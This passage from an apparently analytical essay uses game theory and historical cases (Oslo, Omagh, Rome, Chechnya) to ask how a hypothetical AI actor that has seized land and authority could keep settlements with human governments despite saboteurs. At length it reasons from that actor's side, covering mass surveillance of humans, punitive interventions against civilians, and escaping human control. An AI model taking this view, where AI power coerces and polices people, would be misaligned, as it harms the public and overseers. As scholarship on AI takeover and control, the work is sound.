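Suppose a government has made an agreement with the moderate leaders of an opposing side. Keeping the agreement makes the government more vulnerable, for example by requiring it to give up territory. Some Israelis feared that if they handed over another 13% of the West Bank, as the 1998 Wye accord required, the Palestinian Authority would use the land to resume the conflict from a better position. The government does not know whether the moderates are trustworthy, that is, whether they intend to keep the agreement even when they could gain by breaking it.

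Extremists on the moderates' side then try to attack. Trustworthy moderates try hard to stop them, while untrustworthy ones do much less. The government cannot easily observe this effort, so it judges the moderates mainly by whether an attack happens. If one does, the moderates may have been unwilling or unable to prevent it. The government revises its opinion of them and decides whether to continue with the agreement.

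Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much trust the government should lose after an attack. Suppose the government starts with a 0.7 probability that the moderates are trustworthy, and believes that trustworthy moderates would stop 90% of attempted attacks and untrustworthy ones would stop 20%. The probability that the moderates are trustworthy and an attempted attack succeeds is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that they are untrustworthy and it succeeds is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After a successful attack, the probability that the moderates are trustworthy therefore falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.23.

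Now suppose the moderates are weak, so that even trustworthy ones could stop only 25% of attempts. The first probability becomes 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and the second is still 0.24. After the same attack, trust is 0.525 / 0.765, or about 0.69. The government has learned almost nothing, because it expected most attacks to succeed whether or not the moderates were trustworthy.

The table adds an intermediate case and shows what happens if the government learns that the moderates have stopped an attempt.

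| Attempts that trustworthy moderates would stop | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Trust after a successful attack | Trust after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

Attacks therefore do the most damage to trust when the other side thinks the moderates are strong, which is Kydd and Walter's main finding. Fewer attacks succeed when the moderates are strong, and each one they prevent increases trust, but a single successful attack may be enough to end the agreement.

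Whether the remaining trust is enough depends on what the government would lose if the moderates betrayed it. Let s be the value to the government of an agreement that the moderates keep, b its value if they break it, and w the value of going back to war now. Continuing is better than war if trust is above (w − b) / (s − b). In the running example, war is worth w = 0.56 to the AI side. Suppose it has conceded 0.34 to humanity, so s = 0.66, and betrayal would leave it with b = 0.46. Continuing is then better if trust is above 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. One attack would end the agreement if the AI side believed that trustworthy human leaders would stop 90% of attempts, but not if it believed they would stop 50% or 25%.

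The model may also explain why outsiders did so little measurable harm in Nilsson's study. If a government makes peace with one rebel group and a rival group keeps fighting, the rival's attacks reveal little about the group that signed, because it never controlled them. Attacks reveal more about a signatory when the attackers come from a movement or territory that it claims to govern.

### The Hamas bombings of 1996 and the Omagh bombing of 1998

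Kydd and Walter apply their model to the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians, which began in 1993. Hamas, an Islamist movement that rejected the process, often attacked when the two sides were about to ratify or implement an agreement. In January 1996 Yasser Arafat, whose organisation had signed the Oslo accords, won the Palestinian presidency with almost 90% of the vote. Over nine days that February and March, suicide bombers, most of them from Hamas, killed nearly 60 people in Israel.

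Kydd and Walter argue that Arafat's victory made these attacks more damaging. It showed Israelis that he was popular and powerful, and many concluded that he could have stopped Hamas but had chosen not to. In May, Benjamin Netanyahu of the Likud party, a critic of Oslo, beat Prime Minister Shimon Peres by about one percentage point. The process slowed but did not end at once, and the two sides trusted each other less.

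The Good Friday Agreement, by contrast, survived the bombing of Omagh, a town in Northern Ireland. The British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's main parties reached the agreement in April 1998, and voters approved it in May. On 15 August the Real IRA, a small republican group that opposed the peace process, exploded a car bomb in Omagh's town centre. It killed 29 people, more than any other single attack in Northern Ireland during the conflict. Unionists and Sinn Féin, the party linked to the much larger Provisional IRA, still formed a joint government at the end of 1999.

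This fits the model if unionists believed that Sinn Féin could not have prevented the attack. The Real IRA had split from the Provisional IRA the previous year because it rejected the Provisionals' ceasefire, so it was clearly not under their orders. Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams, also condemned the bombing without qualification. Many unionists still distrusted Sinn Féin, but the dispute that delayed the joint government was mainly about the Provisional IRA's weapons. A Bayesian would treat keeping those weapons as stronger evidence of bad faith than an attack by a rival group.

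The cases differ in other ways, so perceived control may not explain the different results. Israel held an election less than three months after the bombings, while voters in Northern Ireland had already approved the agreement and elected an assembly. Britain and Ireland could use their own police to pursue the Real IRA, whereas Israel had handed over security in the main Palestinian cities to Arafat's police. Peres also lost support among Arab citizens of Israel after a military operation in Lebanon in April 1996, and the election was so close that this may have mattered as much as the bombings. Hamas said the bombings were revenge for Israel's killing of the bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash in January, so they may not have been an attempt to wreck Oslo.

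Arafat's response shows how hard it can be to prove good faith. After the bombings, his police arrested hundreds of Hamas supporters. But Kydd and Walter point out that even a sincere crackdown may fail to reassure the other side if an attack still succeeds and that side cannot see how much the moderates are doing.

### Judging human governments from the outside

For this reason, Kydd and Walter recommend that third parties monitor how both sides carry out an agreement. An AI actor might be able to do much of this monitoring itself. With access to police records, communications and camera footage, it could check whether a government had pursued the attackers, rather than judging the government only by whether the attacks succeeded.

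Suppose an attack has cut an AI actor's trust in a human government from 0.7 to 0.23, and the AI actor then looks for evidence that the government made a serious effort to prevent the attack. If 90% of trustworthy governments and 10% of untrustworthy ones would leave such evidence, finding it would raise trust to 0.72, slightly higher than before the attack. But governments that knew what the AI actor was looking for might stage arrests. If half of the untrustworthy governments could produce convincing evidence, finding it would raise trust only to 0.34. In this example, the AI actor needs trust of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement, so it would still abandon it.

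Monitoring on this scale would also require people to accept close surveillance by the AI actor, which some would see as a reason to resist. A government might refuse access for legitimate reasons, such as protecting its informants, and the AI actor might mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt.

Better information would not help if the AI actor misunderstood how much control governments have. If it consisted of many copies that reliably followed the same instructions, it might expect a president to have similar control over soldiers and citizens. Suppose a trustworthy government can stop only 25% of attacks, but the AI actor thinks it could stop 90%. The first successful attack will cut its trust in the government to 0.23, and the second will cut it to less than 0.04. The AI actor would conclude that a government doing its best was acting in bad faith, because it had reasoned correctly from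 a false assumption.

People make this kind of mistake too. In Rwanda, analysts disagreed about whether Habyarimana supported the extremists or feared them. Stedman reports that American officials close to the negotiations saw no split between him and the extremists, and assumed he could bring his followers into the peace process. If he was afraid the extremists would kill him, pressuring him more could not have produced what the officials wanted.

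Underestimating a government's control would cause the opposite problem. If the AI actor believed that even a trustworthy government could stop only 25% of attacks, it would take fourteen successful attacks in a row to reduce its trust from 0.7 to below 0.5. An untrustworthy government could use that tolerance to let attacks continue while claiming to be helpless. Governments would have a reason to appear weak, although they would want to appear strong when negotiating the agreement and promising to enforce it.

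The AI actor would need to estimate how much control a government has over the attackers separately for each kind of attack. A national army that shells a data centre is probably following orders, while a militia may or may not be under government control. An attack by someone with no links to any organisation would be very weak evidence about a government's intentions. Timing also matters, because extremists have the strongest reason to attack just before a vote or when the parties are about to carry out an important part of an agreement. A sudden increase in attacks at such a time does not necessarily mean that a government has changed its policy.

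The parties can also design the agreement to require less trust. In the example, the AI side needs trust of 0.5 because betrayal would reduce its payoff from 0.66 to 0.46. If it made its concessions in small stages, betrayal at any one stage might leave it with 0.54. It would then need trust of only 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.17, and could continue even after an attack had cut trust to 0.23. Greater power would not necessarily lower the trust an AI actor needs. A much stronger actor would lose less from betrayal but also gain less from peace, and the trust it needs depends on the ratio between the two.

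Humans would have to make similar judgements about the AI actor. If one of its systems attacked a power station, people would need to decide whether the AI actor had ordered the attack or lost control of that system. Many would probably assume it had complete control over its copies. If so, an attack by a stray system could do more damage to the agreement than an attack by a human militia, because people would find it harder to believe the AI actor had been unable to prevent it.

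## Individual saboteurs and agreements that tolerate some attacks

An organised spoiler has leaders who can call off its attacks if the terms are good enough. People who attack alone have no such leaders, so no government can promise an AI actor that nobody will ever attack it.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose 8 billion people live under a settlement and each year one in ten million of them is willing to attack the AI actor. That is 800 people. If 5% of them succeed, there are 40 successful attacks a year. A settlement that became void after any successful attack would last about nine days on average. If the attacks were independent, its chance of surviving the first year would be about 4 in a billion billion.

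Making attackers rarer helps, but even if only one person in a billion were willing, there would still be a successful attack every two and a half years on average. For an even chance of a decade without one, the world could contain no more than one or two willing people each year. If there were still 800, the same chance would require security good enough that only about one in 11,500 succeeded.

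Real attacks may not be independent, because one attack can inspire others. If they came in bursts of ten, there would be four bursts a year, and the settlement would last about three months instead of nine days. That is still far too short for anyone to rely on it when building a power station or giving up a weapon.

### Attacks on AI companies and data centres in 2025 and 2026

People have already begun to attack AI companies and their infrastructure, though the AI systems involved are not AI actors in the sense used here. In September 2025, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on targets such as data centres. The most disruptive attack on a data centre that year had little to do with AI. Demonstrators in Nepal set fire to one in Kathmandu during protests over problems such as corruption and unemployment, and internet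 access failed across the country (The Soufan Center, 2025).

More serious incidents followed in the United States. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, according to *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the police had not named a suspect or given a motive.

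Days later, on 10 April, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, as Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports. They allege he also went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The federal complaint, quoted in CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), describes him as an opponent of AI who had written about "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, called it a vandalism case and said prosecutors were exploiting his mental illness.

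On 21 June an explosion and fire damaged an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona. In November a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man on five felony charges, according to Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) adds that the suspect injured himself. The substation supplies a nearby data centre, but this does not prove that the data centre was the target.

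Threats have been more common than attacks. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that executives across the industry were reconsidering their security.

These cases suggest that the rate in the example is not absurdly high. The United States has about 340 million people, so one willing attacker in ten million and a 5% success rate would mean 1.7 successful attacks there a year. The shooting, the firebombing and the explosion make three in the first half of 2026, if all three count as successful attacks on AI targets. The true number may be higher, because most such attacks are minor and often go unnoticed, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. An AI actor that had taken land and authority from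 humans might also face much more hostility than companies that sell chatbots do.

Very few opponents of AI are violent, however. The AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, which would be around 170 million people. Many organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home (The Soufan Center, 2026). The authorities prosecuted the suspect, and police looked for a possible accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). They could tell the suspect apart from the millions who share some of his views. An AI actor would need to do the same, and also to distinguish private attackers from states.

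### Why damage matters more than the number of attackers

The explosion in Mesa caused nearly $148,000 of damage. Forty such attacks a year would cost $5.9 million, and ten times as many attackers would raise this to $59 million. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so either sum would be negligible to an AI actor with a large share of it.

In the running example, peace saves a fifth of the resources the two sides are dividing. For 40 attacks a year to cancel this entire gain, each would have to destroy 0.5% of all resources. That share of a year's world output is $500 billion, more than three million times the damage in Mesa.

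A single attack could do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose one successful attack in 4,000 destroyed a tenth of a year's output. With 40 successful attacks a year, this would happen about once a century, but the average loss would be around $100 billion a year, or 17,000 times the loss from ordinary attacks. Someone who could do this at will would have the same veto over a partial settlement as the nuclear-armed state, except that nobody would know whom to negotiate with.

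The AI actor can limit this damage by spreading its machines over many sites. If it divides them evenly among 1,000 sites, an attack on one site can destroy only 0.1% of them. This works less well against cyberattacks, because machines that run the same software share the same weaknesses.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

People disagree about whether individuals will become able to do damage on that scale. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a new technology made mass destruction easy. In his thought experiment, physicists discover that anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Governments might try to ban the research or confiscate the materials, but they would have to succeed everywhere.

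Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have very diverse motives. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

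In such a world, if one person in a billion tried to use the weapon each year and 5% of them succeeded, civilisation would last two and a half years on average. If such people were ten times rarer, it would still last only 25 years. Bostrom's "easy nukes" case therefore leads to proposals for much more intensive policing and stronger global government.

Bostrom does not mainly try to prove the hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too heavily on government to prevent them. The astronomer Ćirković proposes two measures that he considers more modest. Researchers would map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance, and deradicalisation programmes would reduce the number of people who want to use them.

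Evidence about AI and terrorism so far partly supports both sides. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that extremists will rely mostly on commercial and open-source tools, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about Islamic State, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately increases the severity of more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. Bostrom's concern could still hold even if most attacks remain small, because his argument depends on the worst case.

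AI could also let one person carry out many attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a December 2026 FBI warning that hackers were using AI agents against governments and infrastructure. If each of the 800 willing attackers could make 100 attempts a year instead of one, a 5% success rate would produce 4,000 successful attacks. But the defender can automate too. The FBI recommended automatic containment, and an AI actor would probably be much better at automated defence than today's organisations are.

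The technologies that worry Bostrom might also affect the two sides very differently. An engineered disease might pose little danger to an AI actor, unless the AI depended on human workers or the disease weakened a government that was enforcing the settlement. The greater danger to the AI actor would be something that destroyed machines or software everywhere, such as a rival AI that humans built to fight it.

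### Limited penalties in a repeated game

Even if each attack does little damage, the AI actor has a reason to respond. If it ignored every attack, a government could secretly organise attacks and blame them on individuals. Game theorists study this problem using repeated games with imperfect monitoring, in which the parties interact many times and cannot be sure whether the other side broke the rules.

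Suppose cooperation is worth 4 to each side in every period and conflict is worth 1. Each side has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning it values a payoff in the next period at 0.95 times the same payoff now. Uninterrupted cooperation is then worth 4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80 in total to each side, while permanent conflict is worth 20.

Now suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance of an unauthorised violation, which the government neither ordered nor could prevent. If the AI actor responds to any violation with permanent conflict, the value V of the relationship must satisfy

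V = 4 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 20).

This gives V of about 40.7, so permanent retaliation destroys almost half the value of cooperation although neither side ever cheated. If conflict instead lasts for two periods and cooperation then resumes, the equation becomes

V = 4 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²V)),

and V rises to about 70.6.

The short penalty still deters some deliberate cheating. At the start of a penalty, the relationship is worth about 65.7, or 4.9 less than it would be without the penalty. Cheating raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 100%, so a government that cheats expects to lose 0.95 × 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.2. It will not cheat for a smaller gain.

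Longer penalties deter larger gains but waste more of the value of cooperation, as the table shows.

| Length of penalty | Value of the relationship | Largest gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 74.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 periods | 70.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 periods | 62.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 periods | 54.0 | 11.7 |
| Permanent | 40.7 | 17.7 |

The best penalty is the shortest one that deters the most tempting kind of cheating. If a government could gain at most 4 by sponsoring an attack, a two-period penalty would be enough, and a permanent one would sacrifice another 30 units of value for no benefit. But if cheating would let one side permanently disarm the other, the gain might be well above 17.7, and no penalty in the table would deter it.

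Economists developed models like this to explain price wars between firms in a cartel. In a well-known version by Edward Green and Robert Porter, published in 1984, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. When the price falls too low, all the firms compete for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so they all know that weak demand caused the fall in price. They still fight the price war, because if they forgave every fall, each firm would start to cheat.

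This differs from Kydd and Walter's account, in which an attack matters because it changes one side's opinion of the other. In the repeated game, the AI actor may be confident that the government is innocent and still impose the penalty, to preserve the government's incentive to remain innocent. This is hard to defend as justice, and it means the penalty should be something both sides can tolerate for a while, such as a suspension of trade, rather than an attack on people uninvolved in the violation.

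#### Choosing what triggers a penalty

If 40 successful attacks a year occur independently, an average of 3.3 a month, there will be at least one in about 96% of months. A rule that penalised every attack would therefore leave the parties in almost constant conflict, and a government would have little to lose by adding an attack of its own. A better rule would impose penalties only when attacks were unusually frequent. Seven or more would happen by chance in about 5% of months. If a government secretly sponsored enough attacks to double the rate, there would be seven or more in about half of all months. The AI actor could therefore ignore months with fewer than seven attacks and still have a good chance of penalising a government that cheated for long.

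Investigating attacks would also help. Suppose the AI actor could prove that four-fifths of the unauthorised violations in the repeated game were unauthorised, and waived the penalty for those. The chance of a mistaken penalty would fall from 10% to 2% per period. With a two-period penalty, the relationship would then be worth 77.9, and the penalty would also deter violations with slightly larger gains, of just over 5. This assumes that a guilty government could never pass the same test.

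The rule may also encourage attacks, because someone who wants conflict can see that one successful attack will produce two periods of it. If the chance of a violation rose from 10% to 50% per period, the relationship would be worth only 51.1. The penalty would also deter a government from cheating only if it stood to gain no more than about 1.4, because it would often have suffered the penalty anyway. The AI actor could reduce saboteurs' incentive to attack by keeping the threshold secret, but then governments would not know what they had to prevent.

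### Many contracts instead of one treaty

A limited penalty lets a single agreement survive a violation. Another approach is to avoid relying on a single agreement. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher whose argument about war between humans and AI began this discussion. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and often have goals that conflict with other people's.

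Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma between two players, "humans" and "AIs". If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because if an AI system broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system develops a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

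The model also shows why it matters that the contracts are separate. When one party breaks a contract, a court orders compensation, and after legal costs each side gets 2 instead of 3. If parties break 1% of their contracts, the average trade is worth 2.99 to each side, and the total passes 5,000 after 1,673 trades instead of 1,667. If all the trades fell under one treaty that ended with the first breach, they could expect only about 100 trades, worth roughly 300 to each, and attacking would look far better.

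Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that contracts could also reduce the number of willing attackers by giving more people something to lose. Contracts would probably do less to deter someone who believed AI was about to kill everyone.

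#### How far contracts could protect a settlement

The benefits of trade depend on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 60 today, so attacking for 5,000 is always better. Trade is better only if the discount factor is above 0.9994 per trade. If trades happen every day, this is less demanding than it sounds, since it means valuing next year's payoffs at about 80% of this year's. If trades happened once a year, very few parties would be patient enough.

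Even when both sides are patient, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace, because a side that expects to be attacked does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate. Repeated attacks by individuals could weaken that signal, especially if courts in some countries refused to punish the attackers.

Their model does not represent such attacks. It treats all humans as one player, and any attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, after which the game ends. They argue that smaller attacks would be unwise because the victim's allies would retaliate. For example, an AI system that killed one chief executive would face a much larger group of humans. This may be true for a player who expects to survive and continue bargaining, but a saboteur may not care about retaliation. For the contracts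 to survive sabotage, the AI side would have to treat it as one person's crime rather than humanity's decision to attack.

The right to sue would let AI systems respond to sabotage without force. A court could order a saboteur to pay for damage to a data centre, but most people could not pay even the $148,000 of damage in Mesa, let alone the price of a large data centre. An insurance fund or the local government could compensate the AI side more reliably, but this would give the saboteur no additional reason to stop.

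Salib and Goldstein also want the law to impose duties on AI systems, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Some of these duties would prevent AI systems from using their new wealth to become too powerful, for example by forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight. To ensure that AI systems would have a lot to lose by attacking humans, they suggest that humans might build a system able to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Such a system would deter an AI actor, but it would also be a target for saboteurs, because anyone who gained control of it could do far more damage than they could with their own weapons.

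Salib and Goldstein limit the proposal to AIs of "moderate power", a wide range around human ability in which an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would still risk heavy losses in a war. They argue that trade could remain worthwhile even when AIs are better than humans at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on jobs that humans can do. This argument fails if humans use up something that the AI needs more, such as energy, or if the AI can do everything it wants without them. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are already strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no losses.

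Within the range they consider, the outcome depends entirely on whether human courts and police will enforce an AI system's claims against their own citizens. A judge might have to order a popular local company to hand over computing power, or imprison someone for burning down a building that many of their neighbours also wanted gone.

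## Human governments that enforce a settlement on their own populations

An AI actor strong enough to impose a settlement might also be able to police humans itself. Human empires with comparable power over their subjects have often left policing to local rulers, an arrangement called indirect control. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) describes how early imperial Rome guarded its enormous borders with fewer than 30 legions of about 6,000 men each and a similar number of auxiliaries. Client kings and tribes kept order in return for subsidies, and the legions served mostly as a threat. Rome stationed no troops in Judea while King Herod ruled it, but later needed up to three legions there.

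Local enforcers know the population better than outsiders do, and people may resent them less. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian troops and pro-Russian Chechen units both swept Chechen villages for insurgents. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell by about 40% after Chechen sweeps, relative to similar sweeps by Russians alone. He suggested that the Chechen soldiers were better at identifying insurgents and at making credible threats against civilians who would not cooperate. If so, the result is good evidence that local knowledge helps, but not that people resent local enforcers less.

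An AI actor with access to phones and cameras might know a town better than its police do. It would then need local informants less, though it might still prefer human police if people were more willing to attack machines than human officers.

### In-group policing and spirals of retaliation

James Fearon and David Laitin asked in 1996 why members of different ethnic groups usually live in peace, although they have many chances to cheat or attack one another. In their model, people meet at random, both within and across groups. They know the reputations of individuals in their own group but cannot tell outsiders apart, so someone wronged by an outsider knows the culprit's group but not which member it was.

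Fearon and Laitin describe two ways groups can keep peace with each other. In a spiral equilibrium, if one person cheats an outsider, the victim's whole group stops cooperating with the culprit's whole group, and everyone behaves well because they expect any dispute to spread. Under in-group policing, the victim's group does nothing because it expects the culprit's own group to identify and punish the person responsible.

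A simplified example shows when each penalty can deter cheating. Suppose each person has one meeting per period, a peaceful meeting is worth 1, and cheating an outsider brings an extra gain of 3. Any penalty lasts ten periods, and the discount factor is 0.95. If only 10% of a person's meetings are with outsiders, that person loses about 0.8 from a spiral that ends those meetings, which is too little to deter cheating. If the person's own group refuses to cooperate instead, the loss is about 6.9, which is enough. For someone who has 90% of their meetings with outsiders, the figures are reversed, so only the spiral deters cheating.

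Most people deal mainly with other people. Losing a job, friends or liberty would therefore probably deter a potential saboteur more than losing access to an AI actor's services, unless humans depended on those services for most of what they needed.

In-group policing also copes better with mistakes. In a spiral equilibrium, a false rumour or one drunken assault can end cooperation for everyone, while in-group policing confines the penalty to the culprit. But the group must be able to identify the culprit, and its members need a reason to punish one of their own, such as a penalty for refusing. The victims' group must also refrain from retaliating, because otherwise members of the culprit's group gain little by handing anyone over.

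The model of in-group policing fits theft and brawling better than resistance. A thief acts for private gain, so neighbours may welcome an arrest, but a saboteur may claim to act for the whole group, and if enough neighbours agree, they will hide the saboteur and shun the police. In-group policing of sabotage is therefore likely to work only where most people value the settlement, or at least fear the consequences of its collapse.

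### Why an outside power punishes a government that is doing its best

An AI actor that leaves policing to a human government may be unable to see how hard that government is trying. Padró i Miquel and Yared analyse this problem as a repeated game between an outside power and a local ruler. In each period, the outside power can leave the ruler in charge or intervene directly. A ruler left in charge secretly chooses whether to make an effort to prevent disturbances, which makes large ones less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the outside power intervenes, it also chooses how much force to use.

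The lowest level of force in the model is whatever best prevents trouble at the time, such as a curfew in the neighbourhoods most likely to riot. Anything above that, such as a region-wide curfew or destroying property, is pure punishment, which harms both sides without reducing immediate disturbances. Both sides would do better if the local ruler made an effort to prevent disturbances and the outside power stayed away. But a ruler who expected no punishment would make no effort, and the outside power would then prefer to take over.

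In the best equilibrium, the two sides alternate between cooperation and punishment. During cooperation, the ruler always tries to prevent disturbances. When a large enough disturbance occurs, the outside power intervenes with more force than it needs to restore order, and cooperation later resumes. As in Green and Porter's price wars, the outside power punishes a ruler it knows to be innocent, because otherwise the ruler would stop trying.

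For example, suppose a large attack occurs in 10% of months if the government makes an effort and 40% if it does not. Effort lowers the government's payoff by 1 a month, a month of intervention lowers it by 6, and the discount factor is 0.95. The AI actor then has to intervene after about 75% of large attacks to make effort worthwhile, so the country spends around one month in 14 under intervention. If the punishment is harsher and a month of intervention lowers the government's payoff by 11, the AI actor can forgive more often. It needs to intervene after only 36% of large attacks, and the country spends about one month in 29 under intervention.

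However, the AI actor cannot credibly threaten unlimited force, because it also loses by using force. Suppose it loses an average of 1 a month to attacks while the government cooperates, and would lose 2 a month by ruling directly. If it failed to punish when the government expected it to, the government would stop cooperating and the AI actor would have to rule directly for good. If it intervenes after 75% of large attacks, avoiding this outcome is worth an extra loss of up to about 7.8 for a one-month intervention, or about 3.8 a month for a two-month intervention. Harsher interventions therefore have to be shorter, because the AI actor will accept the larger monthly loss only if cooperation will resume soon.

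Padró i Miquel and Yared find that the best level of force rises, and interventions become rarer, when disturbances do more damage to the outside power or when using force harms it less. They count foreign criticism among those harms, but an AI actor might not care about it. When effort is more burdensome for the local ruler, interventions become both harsher and more frequent.

Working through a human government may therefore involve periodically coercing civilians. The "agent" in the model can be a leader, a party or a whole society, and harming it can include killing its members. In the east, Rome's client kings had firm control of their territory, so Rome usually punished or demoted the king personally. In the west, tribal leaders had less control over their followers, so Rome punished whole populations.

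In AD 9, Arminius, a noble of the Cherusci tribe with Roman citizenship, led an uprising that destroyed three legions. Rome responded with a brutal campaign from AD 14 to 16. The emperor Tiberius then recalled his general, saying that he himself had achieved more in Germany by diplomacy than by war, and Rome went back to holding the tribes responsible for raids from their land. More raids and punitive expeditions followed in AD 21, 42 and 50. Rome also made a nephew of Arminius king of the Cherusci.

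Russia similarly relied on a local leader after its first war in Chechnya, which killed about 50,000 Chechens and ended in 1996. When Chechen radicals carried out attacks in 1997, Russia pressed the Chechen leader, Aslan Maskhadov, to deal with them. In August 1999, Islamist militias based in Chechnya invaded neighbouring Dagestan, and bombs exploded in Moscow and other cities. Vladimir Putin told Maskhadov to arrest those responsible for the invasion or face further attacks. The war that followed again killed many civilians, although Maskhadov had confronted the radicals. Padró i Miquel and Yared see the war as punishment for a very large disturbance. But Russia also wanted to regain territory it had effectively lost, so it might have invaded even if Maskhadov had controlled the radicals.

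#### Ways to avoid punishing civilians

The outside power can also reward a ruler for keeping the peace. When Padró i Miquel and Yared add payments to the model, a relationship that begins with few large disturbances can reach a point where interventions stop and the outside power pays more after quiet periods and less after bad ones. The same two parties can end up in the cycle of punishment if their relationship begins badly. Fines would be better still, because they benefit the outside power, but a ruler can pay only a limited amount.

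The outside power can also replace the ruler. If replacement is easy enough, it never needs to punish with force. The model assumes that the new ruler is as capable as the old one. This may be optimistic, since people have less reason to obey a ruler whom an AI actor has chosen.

Monitoring the government's efforts would also reduce the need to punish it for bad luck, and so would patience on both sides. In the model, interventions become very rare as both sides care more about the future, because even a small chance of punishment is then enough to motivate the ruler. An AI actor might plan centuries ahead, but a minister who expected to leave office in two years would still need a strong immediate incentive.

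### Concessions that leave extremists in control of the resistance

A government is especially useful as an enforcer if it includes former members of the resistance. *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) examines what happens when a government makes concessions to the moderates in an armed movement. Spain's Basque region gained partial autonomy in the late 1970s. The separatist group ETA killed 73 people in the ten years from 1968 to 1977 and 235 in the next three.

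Bueno de Mesquita argues that violence can rise after a settlement because only the moderates accept the deal. In his model, a movement's level of violence is a compromise between its factions, weighted by their influence. If the moderates want 20 attacks a year, the extremists want 60, and they have equal influence, the movement carries out 40. After the moderates leave, the extremists are free to carry out 60, but violence rises only if they keep enough money and recruits. If they have the resources for only 30 attacks, violence falls even though the movement has become more extreme. He suggests that this happened in Northern Ireland, where the Real IRA never gained control of the Provisional IRA's fundraising network or businesses.

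The government may accept the extra violence because former rebels know how the movement works and can help defeat it. Suppose their help raises the government's chance of winning in any year from 5% to 15%, while the extremists' greater effort raises their own chance of winning from 1% to 1.5% in a year when they survive. The conflict then lasts about six years on average instead of 17. Even at 60 attacks a year, the total number of attacks falls from around 670 to 370.

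The former rebels' help against the extremists also gives the government a reason to keep its promises, since they can stop helping if it breaks them. This works only while there are extremists left to fight. In the model, no deal can include both factions, because once the violence ended the government would have no reason to honour it. Moderates who have made peace may therefore be reluctant to destroy the extremists completely.

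Former rebels also have reason to distrust a government that is too strong. In the model, they will help only if the chance that the conflict ends in a given round is smaller than the share of the concession's value left after subtracting the burden of helping. If that burden equals 40% of the concession's value, the chance has to be below 60%. A very powerful AI actor might find few informants, because people would expect it to win quickly and then discard them. This argument is weaker when the threat comes from lone saboteurs, because new ones would keep appearing after any victory. Informants might then stay useful for as long as the AI actor could not find saboteurs by itself.

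#### Evidence from Israel

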